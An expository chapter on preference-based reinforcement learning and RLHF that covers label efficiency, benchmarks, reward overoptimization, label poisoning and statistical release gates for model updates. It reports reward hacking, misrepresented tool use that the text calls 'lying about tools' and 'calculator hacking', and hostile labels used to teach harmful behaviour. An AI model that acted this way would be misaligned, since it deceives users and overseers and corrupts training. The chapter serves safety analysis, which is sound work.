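After deciding whose feedback to trust, a developer still needs an algorithm to learn from it. Researchers mostly rank these algorithms by how quickly they learn, but a high rank doesn't show that an algorithm is safe. The best-known benchmark for learning from comparisons doesn't measure accidents. Quick learners spend less time making early mistakes, but some of the things that make them quick also make them easier to mislead.

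### Steps and labels

Sample efficiency measures how few interactions with the environment an algorithm needs, and feedback efficiency measures how few human labels it needs. A robot that practises for a million steps but uses only 100 human comparisons has good feedback efficiency and poor sample efficiency. If it instead learns in 10,000 steps while a person scores each one, its sample efficiency is good but its feedback efficiency is poor.

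*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes an algorithm with separate mathematical limits on the number of steps the agent takes and the number of comparisons the teacher makes. When the target is demanding, the limit on steps is larger by a factor of about h, the number of steps in an episode. This makes sense because the teacher compares whole episodes, while the agent has to take every step in them.

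The distinction between real-world steps and labels matters for safety because different people bear the risks. Any step the robot takes in the real world can hurt someone nearby, while labels give the teacher who provides them some influence over how the robot learns to behave.

### PEBBLE and its perfect teacher

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, set out to improve both kinds of efficiency. Their algorithm begins with 10,000 steps of practice without a teacher. During this time the agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

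$$r(s) = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here, s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has visited, so the reward is high when the agent does something unlike its earlier behaviour. Without this phase, the teacher would start by comparing clips of random movements, and those comparisons would teach the agent very little.

The teacher then compares short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' system. That system trained its policy on fresh data each time because the reward changed as the reward model learned. PEBBLE instead keeps the agent's old experience and rescores every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from the same experience many times.

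In most of the tests, a program acted as the teacher and always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in three simulated running and walking tasks. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward, although it received at least as many comparisons as PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues also did some of the teaching themselves, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900.

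### B-Pref and teachers who err

Real teachers make mistakes, so testing an algorithm with a perfect one makes it look better than it is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of them imperfect. In its four tasks, a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The limit on questions to the teacher is 500 to 2,000 in the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 in the arm tasks.

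The teachers come from one formula, which extends Bradley-Terry:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

H is the number of steps in a clip, and r_{i,t} is the true reward of clip i at step t. A very large β gives a teacher who always picks the better clip, and β = 1 gives a noisy teacher who often picks the worse clip when the two have similar rewards. A third teacher always identifies the better clip but reverses one answer in ten. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fifth calls pairs with similar rewards equal.

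The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so the end of a clip counts most. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% of the weight of the last. If a robot bumped into somebody at the start of the clip and then walked well, this teacher would hardly mark it down.

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the older method both performed fairly well when every label was correct, even if the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when some labels were wrong. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) later reported PEBBLE's scores with each kind of teacher. A score of 1 means the agent did as well, on average over training, as one that learned from the true reward.

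| Simulated teacher | Four-legged robot, 2,000 labels | Four-legged robot, 500 labels | Two-legged robot, 1,000 labels | Sweeping arm, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Calls close pairs equal | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Skips some pairs | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Short-sighted | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Noisy | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
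| Wrong one time in ten | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The four-legged robot scored about the same with 2,000 labels, a tenth of them wrong, as with 500 correct ones. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels raised its score from 0.56 to 0.94 with a perfect teacher, but only from 0.48 to 0.55 with one that got a tenth of them wrong. Wrong labels lowered the two-legged robot's score much less, so the damage depends heavily on the task. The standard deviation between runs was around 0.2 in many cases, so small differences in the table mean little.

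These errors are random, and random errors mostly make the agent clumsy. B-Pref doesn't simulate a hostile teacher, whose errors would all be biased in the same direction.

### Learning from even fewer labels

Metcalf and colleagues proposed a remedy called REED. Their reward model also learns to predict what state each action leads to, using everything the agent has done, labelled or not. With only 50 labels, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.83 for the four-legged robot and from 0.21 to 0.66 for the two-legged one. REED also helped when the teacher made mistakes, though less reliably. With 2,000 labels on the four-legged robot, one version of REED scored 0.70, but the other scored 0.47, worse than plain PEBBLE.

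*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEER, which softens the labels, so that "the first clip is better" becomes "the first clip is better with probability 95%". A label treated as certain would make training push the two clips' rewards apart without limit. With the softened label, the ideal gap between the rewards is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. SEER also keeps the policy close to actions in its records, because neural networks tend to overrate actions the agent has never tried.

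With 100 labels, SEER reached 96% of the best performance in Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated cheetah must run fast. The teacher in this test never gave a wrong label, so the result isn't evidence that softened labels protect against mistakes. When Lee and colleagues tried similar softening with a B-Pref teacher that sometimes gives wrong labels, it made almost no difference.

The standard method for language models collects all its human labels on replies from the original model before training starts. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper, argues that this wastes expensive feedback because the model can't try new kinds of reply and have people judge them.

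*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from fixing this. The model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, writes 16 replies to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and the system collects a preference judgment on the pair for which their predictions differ most. In one example, where the task was to label a comment as positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". After every 64 judgments, the system updates both the reward model and the policy.

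This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the standard method achieved with 200,000. The paper also gives a 1,000-fold gain at a million choices, but that figure comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

Earlier methods of this continuous kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number ε to the training signal:

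$$\text{signal} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the predicted chance that the reply beats the other one. With ε = 0.02, for instance, a reply with a 45% chance would get −0.03 instead of −0.05. This makes the policy slightly more inclined to repeat whatever it has just produced. In a laboratory, a collapse costs some computing time. A product that puts each update into use immediately would collapse in front of its users.

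A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices in the experiment, in place of people. The final score was how often this same reward model preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. If the reward model overrates confident wrong answers, a more efficient learner will learn to give them sooner and score higher for it. The results also don't cover refusals or differences between users. Neither does the figure of 10.3 sessions for OpenClaw-RL to adapt to its simulated users, which measures only speed.

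### What a high score can hide

In PEBBLE's tests, Lee and colleagues noticed that an agent trained on the standard hand-written reward for the two-legged robot got the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons, they trained an agent that walked on both.

B-Pref takes its two-legged walking task from the same collection and treats the task's built-in reward as correct. A robot that hops along on one leg can therefore earn the full reward, and the simulated teachers will prefer the hopping clips. The benchmark can measure how fast an algorithm learns the rewarded behavior, but it can't detect that the wrong behavior is being rewarded. In a deployed product, where the reward comes from thumbs up or kept edits, rewarding the wrong behavior is usually a more serious problem than learning slowly.

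B-Pref also averages its results in a way that hides failures. It runs each algorithm ten times and reports the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs. If eight runs score 0.95 and two score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.76, but the interquartile mean is 0.95. Dropping the extremes is sensible for comparing algorithms, since one outlier can otherwise decide the ranking. But a developer who deploys a learning agent in many separate homes also has to deal with the agents that fail.

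### Do fewer steps mean fewer accidents?

The expected number of violations during learning is the number of steps multiplied by the violation rate. An agent that learns in 1,000,000 steps and breaks a limit once in every 10,000 steps causes 100 violations. An agent that learns in 100,000 steps is ten times as sample-efficient, but it is no safer if it breaks the limit once in every 1,000 steps, because it also causes 100 violations.

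One reason to expect the rate to rise is that agents that learn quickly often do so by seeking out unfamiliar states. PEBBLE's first phase rewards the agent only for this. Such exploration is harmless in a simulator, but in a real kitchen a robot could put its arm in a sink full of plates and break them.

The learning phase may also be a small part of an agent's time in use. A home robot that takes ten actions a second for four hours a day takes 144,000 steps daily, so it would finish 100,000 learning steps before the end of its first day. After that, the number of violations depends on how often the trained policy breaks limits. An algorithm that learns more slowly but ends up with a lower violation rate would soon cause fewer violations in total.

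Theoretical work shows that a strict limit on harm makes learning slower. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani et al., 2022) studies constrained Markov decision processes, which limit harm separately from reward. The learner can only estimate the effects of its actions, so a policy that seems to meet the limit exactly may exceed it. To rule this out, the learner has to aim for a stricter limit. For example, if a robot may pass too close to people 0.1 times per trip on average, it might plan for 0.09.

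How much extra data this takes depends on the slack, ζ, which is how far inside the limit the safest possible policy stays. A small slack leaves room for only a thin safety margin, which requires precise estimates. The number of samples in the bound grows with 1/ζ², so halving the slack quadruples it.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds for a learner that has to gather its data by acting. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

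$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ if small violations are allowed,} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \;\text{ if none are}$$

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε how far the result may fall short of the best policy. The first bound matches the known minimum for learning with no safety limit, so in this theory adding a limit that the learner may slightly overstep requires no extra samples. Ruling out violations multiplies the bound by H²/ζ². With episodes of 100 steps, that factor is 100 for a slack ζ of 10 and 400 for a slack of 5. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² factor in tasks judged by their long-run average reward.

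A ranking by sample efficiency would therefore put an algorithm that respects a strict limit below one that doesn't. As with any such budget, the guarantee still doesn't cover accidents during learning.

### Fewer labels give each one more weight

If an algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the labels, and the developer therefore collects only a tenth as many, an attacker with a fixed number of accounts supplies ten times the share of labels. For example, ten hostile labels are 0.5% of 2,000 but 5% of 200.

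A developer could still collect 2,000 labels for an algorithm that can learn from 200, and the usual defences against poisoning would still apply. But feedback efficiency is meant to save labels, so most developers will presumably collect fewer. Asking about the most uncertain pairs could both hinder and help an attacker. The system chooses the questions, so the attacker can't simply pick a topic and flood it, but a false answer changes the most where the system is least certain.

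In Bai and colleagues' demonstration, a person used only 200 labels to teach the simulated cheetah to run on its hind legs. At the labelling pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip training, giving that many labels would take less than 15 minutes. Running on two legs is harmless, but the algorithm would have learned a harmful behaviour in the same way.

Lee and colleagues warn in the B-Pref paper that malicious users might use these methods to teach bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues write that SEER makes both desirable and undesirable behaviour simpler to teach. Metcalf and colleagues go furthest, calling for all systems that adapt to human feedback to have guard rails, such as rules the agent can't break whatever people teach it. Such rules resemble the list, in a change plan, of behaviours that feedback isn't allowed to change.

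The warnings are a few sentences each, and none of the three teams tested how many labels it takes to teach a harmful behaviour. Their agents also learned from scratch, whereas a released chatbot has already been trained to refuse, and false labels would have to overcome that training. The cheetah's 200 labels are therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to corrupt a chatbot, which could be more or fewer.

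### When the reward model runs out

A policy that trains for long enough against an imperfect reward model starts to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with one reward model standing in for people. It labelled pairs of replies, and a second reward model learned from the labels. As the policy trained against the second model, its score from the first rose for a while and then fell. They found that the curve follows

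$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where R is the true reward gained, d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and by d = e^(α/β) the whole gain is gone.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. The true reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. If a worse reward model raises β to 0.6, the true reward peaks at 1.17 when d = 1.9 and falls back to zero at d = 5.3. A limit on d that was safe with the first reward model would let the policy go well past the peak with the second.

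A reward model trained on few labels would probably peak earlier, but nobody can yet calculate how much earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels and found no clean rule for its effect on α and β. A developer who cuts the number of labels therefore has to find the peak again by testing.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgement as a proxy for the true reward. Smaller models were especially prone to pick up on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't stop the decline.

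Training is probably most dangerous after the labels stop. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests with the two-legged robot, the teacher answered questions in ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart, but training went on for 500,000 steps. For more than half of its training, the agent was learning from a reward model that nobody was correcting. The researchers could check the result against the true reward, but a company has no true reward, so it should stop training the policy when its budget for labels runs out.

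### A fast learner can also be corrected fast

The best counterargument is that sample efficiency also makes bad habits faster to correct. If users can teach an agent a bad habit with 50 labels, perhaps the developer can remove it with 50 more. A slow learner would keep doing harm for much longer during correction. PEBBLE's design offers some support for this argument, because a developer who finds out which labels were false can delete them, retrain the reward model and rescore all of the agent's past experience.

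Quick correction helps only once someone has noticed the problem. Suppose a bad habit harms ten people a day and the developer takes two weeks to notice. An agent that then needs ten days to lose the habit harms 240 people, and an agent that needs one day harms 150. If the developer had noticed after one week, either agent would have harmed 70 fewer people.

Removing a behaviour may also take more work than teaching it. If it appears in one reply in 1,000, users have to read about 50,000 replies to give 50 corrections, even if they object every time. An attacker can prompt the agent to produce the behaviour as often as they like, and so can the developer's testers once they know what to look for. The two-legged walk that took 200 comparisons isn't a test of correction, because Lee and colleagues taught it to a new agent instead of retraining the one that hopped.

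A better reason to want feedback efficiency is that a developer who needs only a few labels can be choosy about them. One trusted person can answer 200 questions in a morning, so no anonymous user has to teach the agent. The developer can also have several people answer each question. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The effort of collecting 2,000 labels with a tenth of them wrong would then produce 667 labels with this lower error rate. PEBBLE scored 0.86 on the four-legged robot with 1,000 perfect labels and 0.55 with 2,000 labels from the mistaken teacher, so fewer but more accurate labels could well be better.

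### What to report beside efficiency

Whether a fast learner is safer depends on quantities that efficiency benchmarks leave out, though most of them would be easy to measure in the same simulators. It would be especially useful to compare how many labels it takes to teach the agent a harmful behaviour with how many it takes to remove it. If teaching takes 20 labels and removal takes 200, the algorithm's speed mostly helps an attacker, and if the numbers are reversed, it mostly helps the developer. Testers should run both experiments on an isolated copy of the agent, starting from the version that users would receive.

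| What to report | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during learning | Count every breach of a stated limit from the first step, including practice without a teacher. Give the total and the rate. | The agent learns quickly because it explores dangerously. |
| Labels needed to teach a harmful behaviour | Mix false labels with ordinary ones until the behaviour appears in a set share of test cases. Repeat with different amounts of honest feedback. | A handful of accounts could change the agent for everyone. |
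| Labels needed to remove it | Give that copy honest labels until the behaviour is as rare as before. Test again after more ordinary training. | The agent picks up bad habits faster than it loses them, or they come back. |
| Results for the worst-served users | Score each group of users and each training run separately, and print the lowest score next to the average. | A good average conceals a group that the agent harms, or a run that failed. |

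## Testing an update before release

Figures like these compare algorithms, but before each release a developer also has to decide whether a particular checkpoint should replace the version people are using. A good release check has five steps, starting with automatic tests that need few resources and ending with full use, so that most faulty versions fail before many people use them.

| Step | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
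|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression tests, the same for every checkpoint | Old faults that have come back, and losses since an earlier version | Faults nobody wrote a test for |
| Replay of real conversations | Faults that are fairly common in ordinary use, including new ones | Rare faults, and users' reactions to the new behaviour |
| Expert trial | Odd behaviour that no score measures | Faults that are rare or appear only with certain users |
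| Small release | Problems that depend on live tools and real reactions | Slow harm, rare harm, and harm that users like |
| Full release | Faults too rare for any earlier step | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

A company that releases an update every five hours, as Cursor can, has time for the automatic steps but hardly any for an expert trial. It could release small changes after automatic tests alone and run the full set of checks, including the expert trial, every few weeks.

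An agent with tools can also do damage during a test, so very capable models need containment before release testing begins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping a new model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during research, then testing its alignment and monitoring it closely while employees use it, and only then releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. If an agent never stopped learning, the company would have to renew this documentation indefinitely.

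### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers send a coding assistant 3,000 independent requests for malware and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With n = 3,000, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is still a loose limit for a large product. If users send a million such requests a year, the assistant could answer about 1,000 of them, and that would still be consistent with the test result.

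The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which only bounds the failure rate at about 10%. The result also applies only to the kind of request in the test, so a developer who tests blunt requests in English learns little about the failure rate on polite ones in Turkish.

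### Releasing only with enough confidence

Most tests produce a score instead of a simple pass or fail, and a candidate that scores better than the current version may just have been lucky. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a rule for this situation. The developer chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable chance of error δ. The algorithm returns a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the minimum:

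$$\bar X - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\ge\; \rho_-$$

Here X̄ is the candidate's average score over m test episodes, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and t comes from Student's t distribution. For a large test with δ = 5%, t is about 1.65. If the bound is too low, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use.

Suppose the current policy of a delivery robot scores 0.60, and a candidate averages 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.30. After 100 test episodes, the lower bound on the candidate's average is 0.59, so the robot keeps its current policy. If the average and standard deviation are the same after 400 episodes, the bound is 0.615 and the candidate passes.

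The algorithm can test a candidate without running it. It reuses episodes from earlier policies and weights each one by how much more or less likely the candidate is than the earlier policy to take the same actions. The weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so an episode gets a weight of 1,024 if the candidate is twice as likely to take each of ten actions. The developer of a code editor could apply the same correction to feedback on old versions. For a chatbot, the developer can avoid the weights by having the candidate write new replies, but then needs a new way to score them.

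Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to search for a candidate and keep the rest for a single test. Keeping the test data separate matters because each extra attempt on it gives a bad candidate another chance to pass by luck. A developer who tests two candidates on the same data with δ = 5%, and releases one if either passes, may be wrong up to 10% of the time.

The formula above treats the average score as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. A stricter version drops that assumption but needs more data. On a standard problem in which a car must climb out of a valley, the strict version found a safe improvement with 900 episodes, while the fastest approximate version found one with as few as 50. Every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the chosen δ allowed 5%.

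A later paper extended the rule from poor performance to any harm that a user can measure. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from them, and g is positive when the policy does more harm than the user allows. The probability applies to the procedure, so if a developer repeated it many times with new data, at most a share δ of the attempts would end with the release of a policy that exceeds the limit. A δ of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of users are safe.

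Thomas and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. It avoided harmful changes partly by keeping the existing policy until it had enough evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the framework can't protect against harms that the user never thought to measure.

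### An upper bound on a chatbot's harm

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapted this test to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. It then trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible within a limit on cost, adding a safety margin so that the result will probably pass the final test. For that test, the chatbot answers prompts that played no part in training, and the algorithm releases it only if

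$$\bar C + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\le\; \tau$$

where C̄ is the average cost of the replies and τ is the limit. This is the same formula as before with the sign reversed, because the developer now wants a ceiling on harm.

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 10%, and it never produced a chatbot over the limit. By the calculation for clean tests, 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, which just about supports the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the test rejects a chatbot that is over the limit. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, missed the two strictest.

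The guarantee limits only the average cost, so an update can pass even if some replies are very harmful. If 98% of replies have a cost of −3 and 2% have a cost of +10, the average is −2.74, which is under a limit of zero although one reply in 50 is very harmful. The cost model was also trained only on comparisons, which give information about the differences between costs. Adding five to every cost would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so its training does not make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to check the results, so their check would miss any kind of harm that the model fails to detect.

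GPT-4 also compared replies to 100 prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. A release test would be better if people or well-checked graders marked each reply as harmful or not, and the developer then applied the bound to the share of harmful replies. That share can be interpreted without a cost model, and the developer can set a separate limit for each serious kind of harm.

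### What live feedback does to the guarantee

All these bounds assume that future use will resemble the test data. Thomas and colleagues note that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because the world keeps changing. The changes that usually prompt an update are therefore also a reason to doubt its bound. Chittepu and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of prompts, but they warn that after release, harmful prompts may become more common or users may reword them to escape detection.

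An update can also change how people use the system. If a coding assistant starts handling whole projects, people will give it access to more files and check less of its work. A test built from last month's requests won't include the new kinds of requests people make after the update.

Live data also break the assumption of independence. One person may supply 500 conversations about the same project, and a coordinated group may supply thousands. The formula would count each conversation as separate evidence and produce a bound that is much too tight. The developer can reduce the problem by sampling one conversation per user, or by calculating the spread between users instead of between conversations.

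### A gate that runs 1,750 times a year

When releases are frequent, even a test with a low error rate can let several harmful versions through. A release every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If one candidate in 20 is harmful and the test wrongly passes 5% of those, about four harmful versions reach users every year.

Suppose the gate also wrongly stops 5% of the sound updates. It then stops about 83 sound updates and 83 harmful ones, so half its alarms are false. Engineers who notice this will be tempted to rerun failed tests. If each rerun is independent, allowing two reruns raises a harmful update's chance of passing from 5% to 14%, and about a dozen harmful updates get through. The developer should therefore decide in advance when a rerun is allowed, and combine its results with the original ones instead of replacing them.

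Releasing updates less often greatly reduces how often a harmful one gets through. With 12 updates a year, the same gate would let a harmful version through about once in seven years, even if one update in four were harmful because each contained more changes.

The formal guarantee weakens with repetition as well. The 2015 paper originally put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to

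$$\min\{1,\; k\delta\}$$

With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at one release every five hours. The true chance may be much lower, but the bound no longer guarantees anything.

A developer can keep the total chance of error at 5% over 1,750 releases by dividing that 5% among them, so that each test may have an error rate of only about 0.003%. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% then takes about 10,500 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. The increase is this small because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the error rate permitted for each test. But every release needs new trials, which adds up to about 18 million a year. Automatic graders could handle that many chatbot replies, but a robot couldn't hand over that many mugs.

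The trials need to be new because a test that the developer uses repeatedly gradually becomes part of training. Each result influences which version the company releases, and that version produces the data for the next candidate. Thomas and colleagues point out this bias but still recommend reusing old test data, because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh it. The risk is greater when engineers read the failed cases and add similar examples to the training data. The agent may then learn to handle those cases and little else. One remedy is to keep a second set of tests for which engineers see only a pass or fail result, and to replace that set regularly.

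### Comparing with the last version and the first

Small permitted losses also add up across updates, as in the example where malware refusals could fall to 82.5% in a week. An agent can lose 10 points in 100 updates even if it loses only 0.1 points per update, and 100 updates take three weeks at one release every five hours.

Tightening the limit on how much performance each update may lose wouldn't help much, because tests can hardly measure such small losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 98.9% at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 163,000 trials of each version. Detecting a fall from 99% to 89% takes about 85 trials of each. A developer can therefore easily detect the accumulated loss by comparing the new version with a fixed reference, such as the release that passed the original assessment.

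Comparing an update only with a fixed reference, such as the first release, can miss a drop in performance. If an agent has improved from 90% to 96% since its first release, an update that lowers it to 91% still beats the reference. Also comparing each update with the previous version would catch the drop and show which update caused it.

Both comparisons get harder when the tests change too. A fixed test becomes outdated and invites overfitting, but if the developer replaces it, a higher score may only mean that the new test is easier. Researchers at the FDA addressed this for medical devices that receive successive updates. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, run old and new models on old and new data. Write S(M|D) for the score of model M on dataset D, and let V be the current update. Their measures are

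$$\begin{aligned}
\text{learning} &= S(M_V|D_V) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V)\\
\text{potential} &= S(M_{V-1}|D_{V-1}) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V)\\
\text{retention} &= \sum_{v=0}^{V-1} w_v\, S(M_V|D_v)
\end{aligned}$$

Learning is how much the update improved the model's score on the current data. Potential is how much the old model's score fell when the data changed, which is roughly how much the update could recover. Retention is the new model's weighted average score on all the earlier datasets. The weights w add up to one and are smaller for older data.

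Suppose an X-ray model scores 0.80 on last year's patients and 0.70 on this year's, who are harder to diagnose. An updated model scores 0.78 on this year's patients. Potential, the old model's drop between the two years, is 0.10, and learning, the updated model's gain over the old one on this year's patients, is 0.08. The update therefore recovered most of the loss, even though the reported score fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The change in the reported score always equals learning minus potential. If the updated model scores 0.74 on last year's patients and 0.66 on those from the year before, its retention is 0.71 with the paper's weights, which would worry a hospital that still sees patients like the earlier ones.

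Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on X-rays from a gradually changing mix of sources, with four updates and 300 test patients at each stage. When the model could adapt freely, learning stayed close to potential and retention was steady. When the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network, retention held up but learning never reached potential, so the score declined. In a third experiment with two changes of population, the highest score came at the stage with the lowest potential, so easier patients probably explain much of that score.

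For safety tests, a developer should weight older datasets differently from the paper. Under the paper's setting, a dataset ten updates old has only about 1% of the weight of the most recent previous dataset. That makes sense for X-rays from an obsolete machine, but if an assistant is updated every five hours, its original malware test would count for almost nothing after two days. Tests of the refusals and stop commands that an agent had at release should keep their full weight. Each should also have its own minimum score, because a good average could otherwise hide the loss of one of these behaviors.

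### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests contain only what somebody thought to include. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that draws its tests from ordinary use, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, use software to remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model grades them for each known kind, and the share of bad replies serves as a forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the candidate is released, the same model grades real conversations to check the forecast.

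The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
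| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, but the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

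The simulation did best on types of forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 such cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot. The team had revised these forecasts after the release, but before any member had looked at the outcomes.

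To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what people asked. Engineers can fix some of these differences.

Agents are harder to simulate because each replayed command needs a realistic result, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be reckless. The researchers used another language model to simulate the results of commands in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5%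 of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked these resources.

The method can also miss rare misbehaviour. The team assumed that its audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. To be confident of getting ten cases, they needed the expected number to be 20, or about one in 35,000 replies. For known behaviours, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but that is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

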